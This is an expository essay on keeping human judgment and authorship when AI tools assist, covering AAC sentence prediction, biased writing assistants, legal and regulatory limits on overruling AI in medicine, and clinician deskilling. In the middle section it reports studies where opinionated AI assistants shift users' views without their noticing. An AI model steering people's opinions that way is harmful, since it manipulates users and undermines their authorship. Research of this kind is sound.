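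3. If one is right, she selects the speaker button beside it and the device says it.
4. If one is nearly right, she selects the wrong word and picks a replacement that starts with the same letter.
5. If none is close, she spells out part or all of a word, and the LLM tries again. In the worst case, she spells out the whole sentence.

The same button selects a sentence and speaks it, so the user has to catch any mistake while reading the list. But she has to think of her own sentence before she can type its initials, which should give her some protection against anchoring.

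**Drafting whole replies** removes that protection. The user gives the software a few words, or only the other person's question, and the software supplies much of the content as well as the wording. She can reject or edit a draft before the device speaks it, but she may be judging a message she never had in mind.

In *The less I type, the better*, Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023) had 12 AAC users try an LLM that extended short replies, answered questions about the user's life and turned a few words into requests for help. Participants thought it could save time and effort, and particularly liked the help with requests. They wanted the phrases to match their own style and preferences. Most found the suggestions very useful, but occasionally all four were poor.

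### What SpeakFaster saved

In simulations of a user who never made a mistake, SpeakFaster saved 66 per cent of keystrokes, compared with 48 per cent for an ordinary predictive keyboard. The LLM could produce the intended sentence from the initials of its words alone about two-thirds of the time when it had the preceding conversation, and about half as often when it didn't.

Two men with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away control of the muscles, then tested it with their eye-gaze keyboards. The preprint, *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (2023), gives their speeds in words a minute:

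| | Usual keyboard | SpeakFaster |
|---|---|---|
| First man, scripted conversations | 4.05 | 6.54 |
| First man, unscripted conversations | 4.37 | 6.38 |
| Second man | 8.1 | 10.4 |

The first man's gain in unscripted conversation could be due to chance. The second man's usual speed came from six months of daily life, while his SpeakFaster speed came from 27 phrases in test conversations, so the two speeds aren't quite comparable. Both men saved roughly a third of their keystrokes with SpeakFaster. That is about half the savings in the simulations, partly because real users mistype and select the wrong option.

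Nineteen people without disabilities also tried SpeakFaster on a phone. They typed 13 per cent faster when copying a script but 10 per cent slower when making up their own replies. To explain why the results differed, Cai and colleagues compared the time SpeakFaster saved with the time it added. In scripted conversations, it saved the first man 11.2 seconds of typing per word and added 5.2 seconds, mostly for reading and choosing. For the phone users, it saved 1.4 seconds and added 1.7. Prediction therefore helps most when each keystroke is slow, but people who type slowly also take the longest to correct a bad suggestion.

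### Three letters and a waiting listener

Suppose a physiotherapist asks a woman how her new wheelchair cushion compares with the old one. She wants to say "It hurts more", so she types *ihm* with her eyes. Her software works like SpeakFaster but shows four sentences:

- It helps me.
- It hurts me.
- I hate mornings.
- It has moved.

None is right. The first man in the SpeakFaster study took roughly 4 seconds per keypress, 13 seconds to choose a sentence from a list and 7 seconds to choose a replacement word. At those speeds, she has these options:

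| What she does | What the device says | Seconds until it speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the closest sentence | It hurts me | 25 |
| Replaces "me" with "more" | It hurts more | 40 |
| Spells "mo" and reads a new list | It hurts more | 50 |
| Types every letter without prediction | It hurts more | 56 |

The physiotherapist could say about 100 words in 40 seconds. He might repeat the question, guess the answer or start adjusting the cushion. "It hurts me" is true and would stop him 15 seconds sooner, but he wouldn't learn that the old cushion was better. If her gaze slips up one line, the device immediately says the opposite of what she means.

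She can see that every sentence is wrong, so better explanations or confidence scores wouldn't help her. She needs an easier way to repair the sentence. Frisch and colleagues expect users to accept more of these long predictions as they get tired. They suggest that researchers record when users settle for a sentence that is close enough, because "It hurts me" would count as a success when measured in words per minute.

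### Speed and authorship

Tobias Weinberg, a researcher who has used AAC for over a decade, tested how far personalizing an LLM could make its suggestions his own. He and his colleagues trained a model on seven months of his messages (Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela et al., 2025, *I, Robot?*). He then used it for three months in an app that let him accept a suggestion up to any word and drop the rest.

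Weinberg accepted some or all of a suggestion in 153 of 6,564 messages, and when he did, he usually kept all of it. His speed in those messages averaged 42 words a minute, compared with 31 without suggestions, though it varied widely. He types on an ordinary phone keyboard, so he can ignore a suggestion with little extra effort. Someone who types 4 words a minute might accept far more suggestions.

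Some suggestions expressed his meaning better than he expected. In a conversation that mixed Spanish and English, he typed only 8 of the 25 words in an accurate description of his research. In another, he accepted an ending that was correct but wasn't what he had intended to say. Over time he noticed that the model's suggestions moved conversations towards familiar topics and vocabulary. The training data was also tidier than his real speech, because he had avoided swearing and dark jokes while the app was recording him.

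Weinberg shows people his screen as he types, and they have sometimes mistaken a suggestion for his own words before he accepted it. He could therefore reject a sentence and still appear to have said it. One friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." A private display for suggestions would prevent people from reading them too early, but it might not remove the friend's doubt.

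Users disagree about how much authorship to give up. Weinberg and colleagues report that in an earlier study, *Why So Serious?* (2024), some AAC users were willing to let an LLM do part of the writing so they could make a joke in time. Others worried about authenticity, or that the AI might change how they saw themselves.

### When suggestions change the message

Experiments with other writers suggest that the worry about influence is reasonable. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to argue for one side, which shifted both what they wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards. Most participants didn't notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

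*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* later found the same kind of shift on topics such as the death penalty, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted, and a disclaimer about AI mistakes didn't prevent it. An AAC user who stops an unwanted sentence before the device speaks it may therefore still be influenced by having read it.

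In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens through 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Suggestions typically appeared when a writer paused for about two seconds. Writers often started judging a suggestion before they had finished working out their own ideas, then built on what they had read. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text. On an eye-gaze keyboard, where each letter can take four seconds, a two-second delay would bring up suggestions after almost every letter.

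*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that letting people edit AI text did little to prevent it from distorting how readers saw them. In the main study, 1,501 people wrote paragraphs giving their political opinions, then received an AI version to edit until it reflected their view. They edited it only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases. Readers who didn't know which version they were reading thought the AI-assisted writers were more confident, more extreme and better educated.

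Many writers said the AI version expressed their opinion better than their own version did, and they may sometimes have been right. But most also said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme. Warning a new group of writers that it might do so didn't make them edit more.

The distortion was about half as large when the AI started from the writer's full paragraph as when it had only bullet points or a numerical rating of agreement. This suggests that a tool that fills in words around a user's own sentence will misrepresent her less than one that drafts a reply from a keyword. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that LLMs changed the meaning of essays even when asked to correct only the grammar. In their user study, heavy LLM use made essays more likely to stay neutral, whereas Röttger and colleagues found that AI made opinions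 seem stronger. The direction of the distortion may depend on whether the writer has told the model which side she is on.

A person's feeling that a judgment was their own isn't good evidence that it was. In Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, 50 data analysts worked with an AI agent that leaned towards one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip. The analysts followed the agent on 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, yet more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

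None of these experiments focused on AAC users, whose everyday messages are often requests or small talk and leave less room for political influence. But AAC users may find it harder to resist a suggestion when writing their own sentence takes a minute.

### Slowness also changes what people say

AAC users have a strong reply to these worries: a slow device silences them. A joke that arrives a minute late isn't funny, and someone who needs four seconds per letter has good reason to leave out an explanation or let another person answer. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) describes agency in a conversation as both being able to take part on time and remaining the author of one's words. One of the 27 AAC users in the AFB survey asked for software that could better use context to predict what they wanted to say.

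Other people can restrict an AAC user's words without any AI. AAC Learning Center's *External challenges for individuals who need or use AAC* quotes someone whose helpers wanted them to start with "wants and needs". They couldn't say what they wanted to: "I wanted to make a joke. I wanted to talk about my feelings."

It would be unfair to compare an AI-assisted message only with what the user would have written given unlimited time, because without the software she might have managed a single word or nothing. This is a good argument for offering fast suggestions, but some kinds of suggestion can do more harm than others. A user might reasonably let the software draft a request for a drink, but type the initials of the words she wants to say when someone asks how she would vote.

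Listeners affect this choice too. Frisch and colleagues note that listeners may think less of someone who communicates slowly, but may also wrongly believe that the AI controls what a faster user says. In the cushion example, the accurate answer takes 15 seconds longer than the approximate one. The user can give it more easily if the physiotherapist is willing to wait, even if the software stays the same.

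## The freedom to overrule the tool, at work and in law

A doctor's freedom to overrule a diagnostic tool depends on other people, just as a woman who speaks through a device depends on her listener to wait. The doctor's hospital decides how long she has for each case, her manager may ask why she rejects so many of the tool's results, and a jury may decide whether she was careless.

### What an override button needs behind it

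A person has real power to overrule a tool only if they have enough time, the right information, authority and a workable alternative, and face no penalty for overruling it. An organisation can install an override button without meeting any of these conditions.

Of the things a person needs to overrule a tool, time is the easiest to take away. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes subcontractors of social media companies whose workers have only seconds to review each post that an automated system has flagged. These moderators may be free to reverse any of the system's decisions, but in a few seconds they can catch only obvious mistakes.

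The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in 2018 and 2019 show that people need information and training to overrule a tool. Software called MCAS adjusted the aircraft's stabiliser and sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. The pilots distrusted it, so they were willing to intervene. But Boeing had given them little information about the software and too little training, and in the emergencies they hesitated or struggled to override it.

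People can also have the time and knowledge to overrule a tool but lack the authority. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but EDPS reports that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, and Ofqual asked the society to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

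A person who rejects a tool's output also needs an alternative. In the MASAI trial, radiologists could take a difficult mammogram to a joint meeting. A nurse who doubts a result from IDx-DR, the retina program, can refer the patient to an eye specialist, but only if one has a free appointment. If the clinic bought the software because specialists were scarce, she may have to accept the result or leave the patient without a result.

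Even a short form can discourage people from overruling a tool. Suppose an employment adviser can accept a program's classification with one click but has to spend two minutes writing an explanation to change it. If she disagrees with 10 classifications a day, she can save 20 minutes by accepting them anyway. The explanations are useful because they show where the program fails. An employer could also ask for reasons in a sample of acceptances, so that agreeing isn't always quicker.

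The EDPS notes that people may avoid overruling a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right. For doctors, those consequences could include a malpractice suit, which may come much later.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested this fear in a study that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in invented cases where a radiologist was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Jurors answered yes or no to one question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*. A "no" counted as siding with the patient.

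The researchers randomly varied what jurors learned about AI. The figures for the brain bleed come from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology software.

| What jurors learned about the missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient |
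|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI missed it too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors knew how often its "normal" results were wrong | About 33% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors knew that half of its flags were false | 48.8% |

The lung cancer case showed the same pattern. Jurors sided with the patient 78.7 per cent of the time when AI had flagged the cancer and 63.5 per cent of the time when AI had missed it too.

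The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but jurors could reasonably judge the versions differently, because a doctor who dismissed a warning had a reason to look again that a doctor without one didn't have. The strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are right. If half of a tool's flags are real, a flag means an even chance of a brain bleed, which many people would consider a very strong reason. Yet jurors who learned this became much more lenient. They may have assumed at first that the AI was almost never wrong, which is close to Bernstein's explanation that people think of AI as magic.

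Jurors in a real trial would hear expert witnesses and argue with one another, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. The differences between the conditions are more informative. The experiment also covered only missed diagnoses, so it can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who acted on a false alarm from the AI and put a healthy patient through a procedure.

The cases that reach a jury give a distorted picture of overruling a tool. If a radiologist dismisses 100 of the tool's marks in a year and is right about 99 of them, only the one mistake can lead to a lawsuit over a missed diagnosis.

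Bernstein worries that doctors will respond with defensive medicine, ordering extra scans to protect themselves (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). For example, if an unnecessary follow-up scan does a fiftieth as much harm as a missed bleed, counting cost, radiation and worry, the radiologist should dismiss a mark when the chance of a bleed is below 1 in 50. If the prospect of a lawsuit makes a missed bleed seem twice as bad to her, she will dismiss a mark only when the chance is below 1 in 100. Patients whose chance is between those figures will then get scans that, on average, do them more harm than good.

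Hospitals may be able to reduce this pressure by having radiologists read scans twice. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a second mock-jury study, about a radiologist who missed a bleed that AI had flagged. The patient was then given a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had read the scan twice. Bettelheim points out that doctors may not have time for a second reading. A hospital that schedules only one quick reading may therefore make its radiologists more likely to miss something and more likely to be found liable when they do.

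### The doctors' request for protection

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be held responsible for harmful errors (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*).

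The AMA gives the example of an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. A doctor who can't see the data the system used may be unable to notice the problem. Holding her responsible for the mistake would be unfair and wouldn't make patients much safer, because she couldn't have prevented it.

Contracts can still leave a doctor responsible. In a wrongful-death case in Alabama involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer wasn't held liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. An AMA framework from October 2026 divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, which settle in advance who pays for whose mistakes (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

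The proposed shield, as Bettelheim describes it, would protect a doctor who follows a tool that turns out to be wrong. But it wouldn't obviously cover doctors like the radiologists in Bernstein's experiment, who disagreed with a tool that turned out to be right, because the AI product didn't injure their patients. If legislators protected only doctors who follow the tool, agreeing would become legally safer than disagreeing, which is a poor way to encourage independent judgment. They could reduce this problem by also protecting doctors who had a reasonable basis for overruling the tool and recorded it at the time.

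Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well AI systems perform, because many of the systems are too opaque for a hospital to find their flaws. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts are increasingly concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. But there are still few precedents for how AI changes malpractice law in a field like radiology.

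### What the FDA expects a doctor to be able to check

US law already treats a doctor's ability to check a tool as a substitute for government review in some cases. In 2016 Congress decided that some decision-support software isn't a medical device, which means that its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It issued the guidance on 6 January and replaced it on 29 January with a slightly corrected version. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

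1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern of repeated measurements, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions, or gives her recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

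The first criterion excludes every tool that analyzes scans, including qXR-Detect and Transpara, however clear the explanations that come with their results. The fourth matters most for judgment. If the FDA hasn't reviewed a product, the doctor is the main safeguard against its mistakes, and she can't do that job if she sees only a conclusion. The FDA therefore recommends that developers tell her which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in her patient's record.

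Two of the FDA's examples show where the line falls. One program suggests treatments for patients with kidney failure. Another suggests what to do after a woman's yearly mammogram, using her record and the radiologist's written report instead of the image. Both give a doctor a list of options, and neither is for urgent decisions.

| | Kidney-failure program | Mammogram follow-up program |
|---|---|---|
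| Basis for the options | Named practice guidelines | An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites |
| Information used | Identified, with a note of anything missing | Not adequately disclosed |
| Evidence the doctor can examine | The guidelines and the studies behind them | A summary of performance, without details such as whether the training and test data were separate |
| Reason for suggesting an option to this patient | How the patient matches the guideline's criteria | No information on which factors mattered most |
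| Outcome | Exempt from device regulation | Regulated as a device |

The mammogram program fails only the fourth criterion. Failing it doesn't ban the program or show that it is less accurate. An algorithm trained on 100,000 cases might give better advice than a guideline, but a doctor couldn't tell whether it does from what she sees, so the FDA keeps the right to ask for evidence. This is sensible, because someone else should test the results when the user can't check the reasoning.

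The fourth criterion is weak because it concerns what the software is intended to let a doctor do, which she may not do in practice. Even if a developer provides every guideline and study, the doctor may accept the first option without opening any of them. People often ignored links to sources in the experiments that Warren and colleagues cited. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether their product is usable enough to meet the criterion, but it doesn't require evidence that doctors catch wrong recommendations.

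**Urgent decisions.** The FDA doesn't think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review how it reached its result. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if it uses only ordinary information from the patient's record. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours is also a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to regulate one that estimates longer-term risk from similar data. Covington, a law firm, notes that the FDA still hasn't defined when a decision becomes time-critical.

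In *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm, Cooley, objects to the FDA's reasoning. It notes that doctors make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. That citation is weak, but the concern has much better support. Dratsch and colleagues found that even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, even though they weren't dealing with an emergency.

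In 2022 the FDA interpreted the third criterion to mean that exempt software had to offer a list of options. Developers seemed to need several options even where only one made medical sense, and adding bad choices doesn't give a doctor more freedom. In January 2026 the FDA said it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software might recommend a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

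Cooley says this lets such software count as exempt. Covington's reading is closer to the text, under which a single specific recommendation still fails the third criterion but the FDA chooses not to act. The FDA also doesn't explain how a developer should show that only one option is appropriate. This matters for the doctor's judgment because deciding which options to consider is part of framing the question. If the developer wrongly concludes that only one option is appropriate, the doctor sees one answer and has to think of the alternatives herself.

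The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers counts as a device, and older FDA policies determine which of these products the agency regulates. Covington notes that the new guidance adds no policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers. The fourth criterion concerns whether the user can judge the basis of the advice, a question that is even more pressing for these tools. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, most participants couldn't identify the right condition even when a chatbot had mentioned it.

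### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The FDA's fourth criterion helps decide which software escapes regulation, while Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the EU regulates as "high-risk". These include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a public benefit, as well as many medical devices.

Article 14 is mainly addressed to the maker. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that fit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

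- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EDPS calls this kind of check the "four-eyes principle". It notes that two people who judge separately are less likely to influence each other than those who judge in turn, but that a second person reviewing the first one's decision has more opportunity to reflect on it.

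Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles address information and authority fairly directly. They don't specifically guarantee time, a workable alternative or protection from penalties, although a regulator could reasonably treat some of these as part of "support". A hospital that gave a trained radiologist a stop button but only ten seconds per scan would struggle to call her oversight effective, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

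None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amendments the EU agreed in 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A European clinic that uses a mammogram scorer therefore has more than a year and a half before the Act's oversight rules apply to it, although existing medical device rules already do.

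### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher in technology policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's predictions are, and they often overrule it in the wrong cases. He argued that the policies nevertheless make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about a bad system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and that official takes the blame when something goes wrong.

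IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe or incorrect. According to EDPS, its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many of the oncologists lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations confidently. In the Alabama licence agreement, a clause about who made the final decision protected the company that had built the tool.

Some evidence also suggests that the public shares this view of responsibility. Bettelheim reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins found people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think responsibility shifts unduly to the human operator because people believe she controls how the technology is used.

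Even an overseer with real control may not use it to protect the people affected. EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made decisions about hiring or lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

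One reply to Green is that people oversee some tools much better than others. His argument concerns government algorithms, many of which predict what someone will do, such as commit another crime. An official can't check that prediction by looking at the suspect, whereas a radiologist can look at the spot a tool has marked. But that doesn't help her with a cancer the tool missed, so even in radiology the reply applies to only some errors.

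Another reply is to accept that overseers often fail and design for it. EDPS recommends outside audits that cover the people as well as the software. It also describes how airport security software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Screeners don't know when one will appear, and they learn immediately whether they caught it. This gives them a reason to stay alert when real weapons are rare, and gives the airport a record of how many they miss. A hospital could do something similar with old scans, as long as it kept the test results out of patients' records.

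The legal scholar Johann Laux proposes what the European Data Protection Supervisor calls "institutionalised distrust". Organisations would have to justify an automated system in a detailed report, rotate the people who oversee it, share decisions among several people and publish tests of how well the oversight works. People affected by the system could challenge it in court.

Anyone who accepts these proposals concedes much of Green's case. He accepts human involvement in decisions, but before an agency uses an algorithm, he wants it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to have a say in the approval. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do when this evidence doesn't exist. Green would keep the algorithm out of use. A defender of Article 14 could answer that many systems are already running, and that a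 poorly tested safeguard is better than none. The second point holds if the safeguard catches some errors and people don't treat it as a reason to skip other tests. The EDPS warns that organisations sometimes neglect testing because they expect a person to catch the mistakes.

### Can the patient question the result?

Most discussions of oversight focus on the professional. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026), the philosopher Ji objects that this puts the wrong person at the centre. A doctor may use AI carefully and still leave the patient no chance to understand or question a decision about her own life.

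Patients and others affected by a decision often know things that the overseer doesn't. Ofqual's advisory group couldn't change the grading algorithm, but students and their families protested, and within days of the A-level results the government went back to the teachers' grades. The students had no special knowledge of statistics, but they knew what their own work had been like and had good reason to object.

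A patient needs much the same things as a doctor does to question a result. She must know that software was involved and what information it used. She needs time before the decision takes effect, someone with the authority to change it, and an alternative, such as a second opinion she can afford. She must also be able to object without damaging her care.

European law provides some of this freedom. The EU's data protection law generally gives people a right to human intervention, and to contest the result, when an organisation makes a decision with serious effects on them solely by automated means. The word "solely" could exclude any system in which a person gives the final approval. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by adding someone who signs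 whatever the software proposes.

The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of AI's role in certain decisions with serious effects. The right covers uses such as public benefits and emergency triage, but not medical devices as such. A woman could therefore have this right if software wrongly ranked her as a low priority in an emergency department, but might not if it wrongly cleared her mammogram.

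A Texas law, SB 815, requires an appropriately qualified person to make an insurer's decision that care isn't medically necessary. The state's insurance department can also audit how insurers use AI, according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A human reviewer may help, but a patient still needs to know why she was refused care before she can dispute the decision. If an insurer refuses a scan because her record shows no earlier treatment, she can supply the missing record. That's hard to do if the insurer tells her only that the scan isn't necessary.

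Some researchers design explanations for this purpose, telling people what would have to change for them to get a different result. Ji points out that such explanations usually come after someone else has decided what counts as a good result. They wouldn't help an 85-year-old who objects to surgery because nobody asked how she wants to spend her remaining years.

The right to contest a decision also works best for people who know they have received bad news. Students could see their low grades, and a patient can see that her insurer has refused a scan. But a woman whose cancer the software has missed receives a letter saying her mammogram is normal, so she has no reason to appeal. A screening programme that lets software clear exams by itself could at least say so in the letter, offer a radiologist's reading on request, and tell women which symptoms should bring them back before the next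 appointment.

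## Keeping the user's own skill

A doctor who can no longer tell when a tool is wrong is of little use as a check on it, even if she has the time, authority and legal protection to overrule it. Suppose a tool sorts 900 of 1,000 scans correctly, and a doctor wrongly overturns 18 of those. If she also catches 30 of its 100 mistakes, the total rises to 912. If years of relying on the tool have cut her catches to 10, the total falls to 892, and the clinic would get better results without her. She would also overrule the tool less often than she used to, so her manager might think the tool has improved.

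People can lack a skill for different reasons. An accountant who lets software do a task for ten years may forget how to do it, which is called deskilling. A trainee who has always had the software may never learn the task at all. A profession can also deliberately give up a skill it decides is no longer worth the time. Practice may restore the accountant's skill, but the trainee needs a teacher who still has the skill.

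### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of deskilling by medical AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor, called an endoscopist, pushes the camera to the far end of the bowel and looks for growths called polyps as she draws it back. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. She then decides whether it is one and whether to remove it. The software can't mark a polyp in a fold of the bowel where she never points the camera.

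Endoscopists particularly want to find adenomas, which are polyps that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of their work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced this software in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres were in a trial that switched the software on or off by date, so the endoscopists still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after it arrived, when the endoscopists were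 still getting used to it.

| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it fell at all four centres. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

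The number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 colonoscopies. If the endoscopists were missing more growths than before, they may have been missing mainly the less dangerous ones. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that a modest change might not have shown up in the study.

If the effect is real, it also casts doubt on some of the evidence for the software. Someone who looked only at the second period would conclude that AI raised detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, and wouldn't know that the same endoscopists had reached 28.4 per cent before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have overstated the benefit of AI because the endoscopists in the comparison group also used it on other days.

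### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can show that detection fell, but not that AI was the cause, because nobody knows what the rate would have been in those months without AI. Similar clinics that hadn't bought the software would have given some idea, but the study didn't include any.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for more patients from their waiting lists. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second. If adenomas were less common among the additional patients, the endoscopists would have found them in a smaller share of patients even if they looked just as carefully.

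The results with the software on fit this explanation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same software raised detection by about a fifth. If nothing else had changed, the software should have raised the rate from 28.4 per cent to about 34 per cent on the days with AI, but the rate was 25.3 per cent. Healthier patients would lower the rate both with and without AI. So would endoscopists who had become less careful on all days, and the study's results can't show which of these happened.

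Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37 per cent of the patients. How often endoscopists find polyps depends heavily on that reason. In a Norwegian trial, they found a sizeable polyp in more than half of the patients who came for follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only about 30 per cent of those who came because of symptoms (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

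Chance may also have played a part. The largest fall, about 12 points, was at the centre with the highest starting rate. A centre that has just had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three, regardless of the software it uses.

The fall was also oddly fast, since people with decades of experience don't usually lose an ability in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists who are used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. In a letter to the journal, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov describe the risk as "looking for AI markings and not for polyps". They also point out that the detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of polyp that can lead to cancer, so the study can't show whether endoscopists missed more of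 those.

In their published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors call the study hypothesis-generating and say the field still has to find out whether the effect is genuine. That seems right. Sánchez also considers the study an early signal, and adds that it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill or one that extends to other specialties.

### Later results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted how often the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

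| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The experienced endoscopists found about as many polyps after using AI as before (odds ratio 0.93, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's odds ratio was 0.69, so a fall of that size looks unlikely here. But these endoscopists hadn't found more polyps with AI either, and people who benefit little from a tool may never come to rely on it. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which are the easiest to miss.

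In the last stage, the inexperienced group's gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between endoscopists (odds ratio 1.03). The group's unadjusted average still showed part of the gain, but the three members with the lowest detection rates at the start each did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that stage, which pushed the average up. The group also had about 17 more months of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

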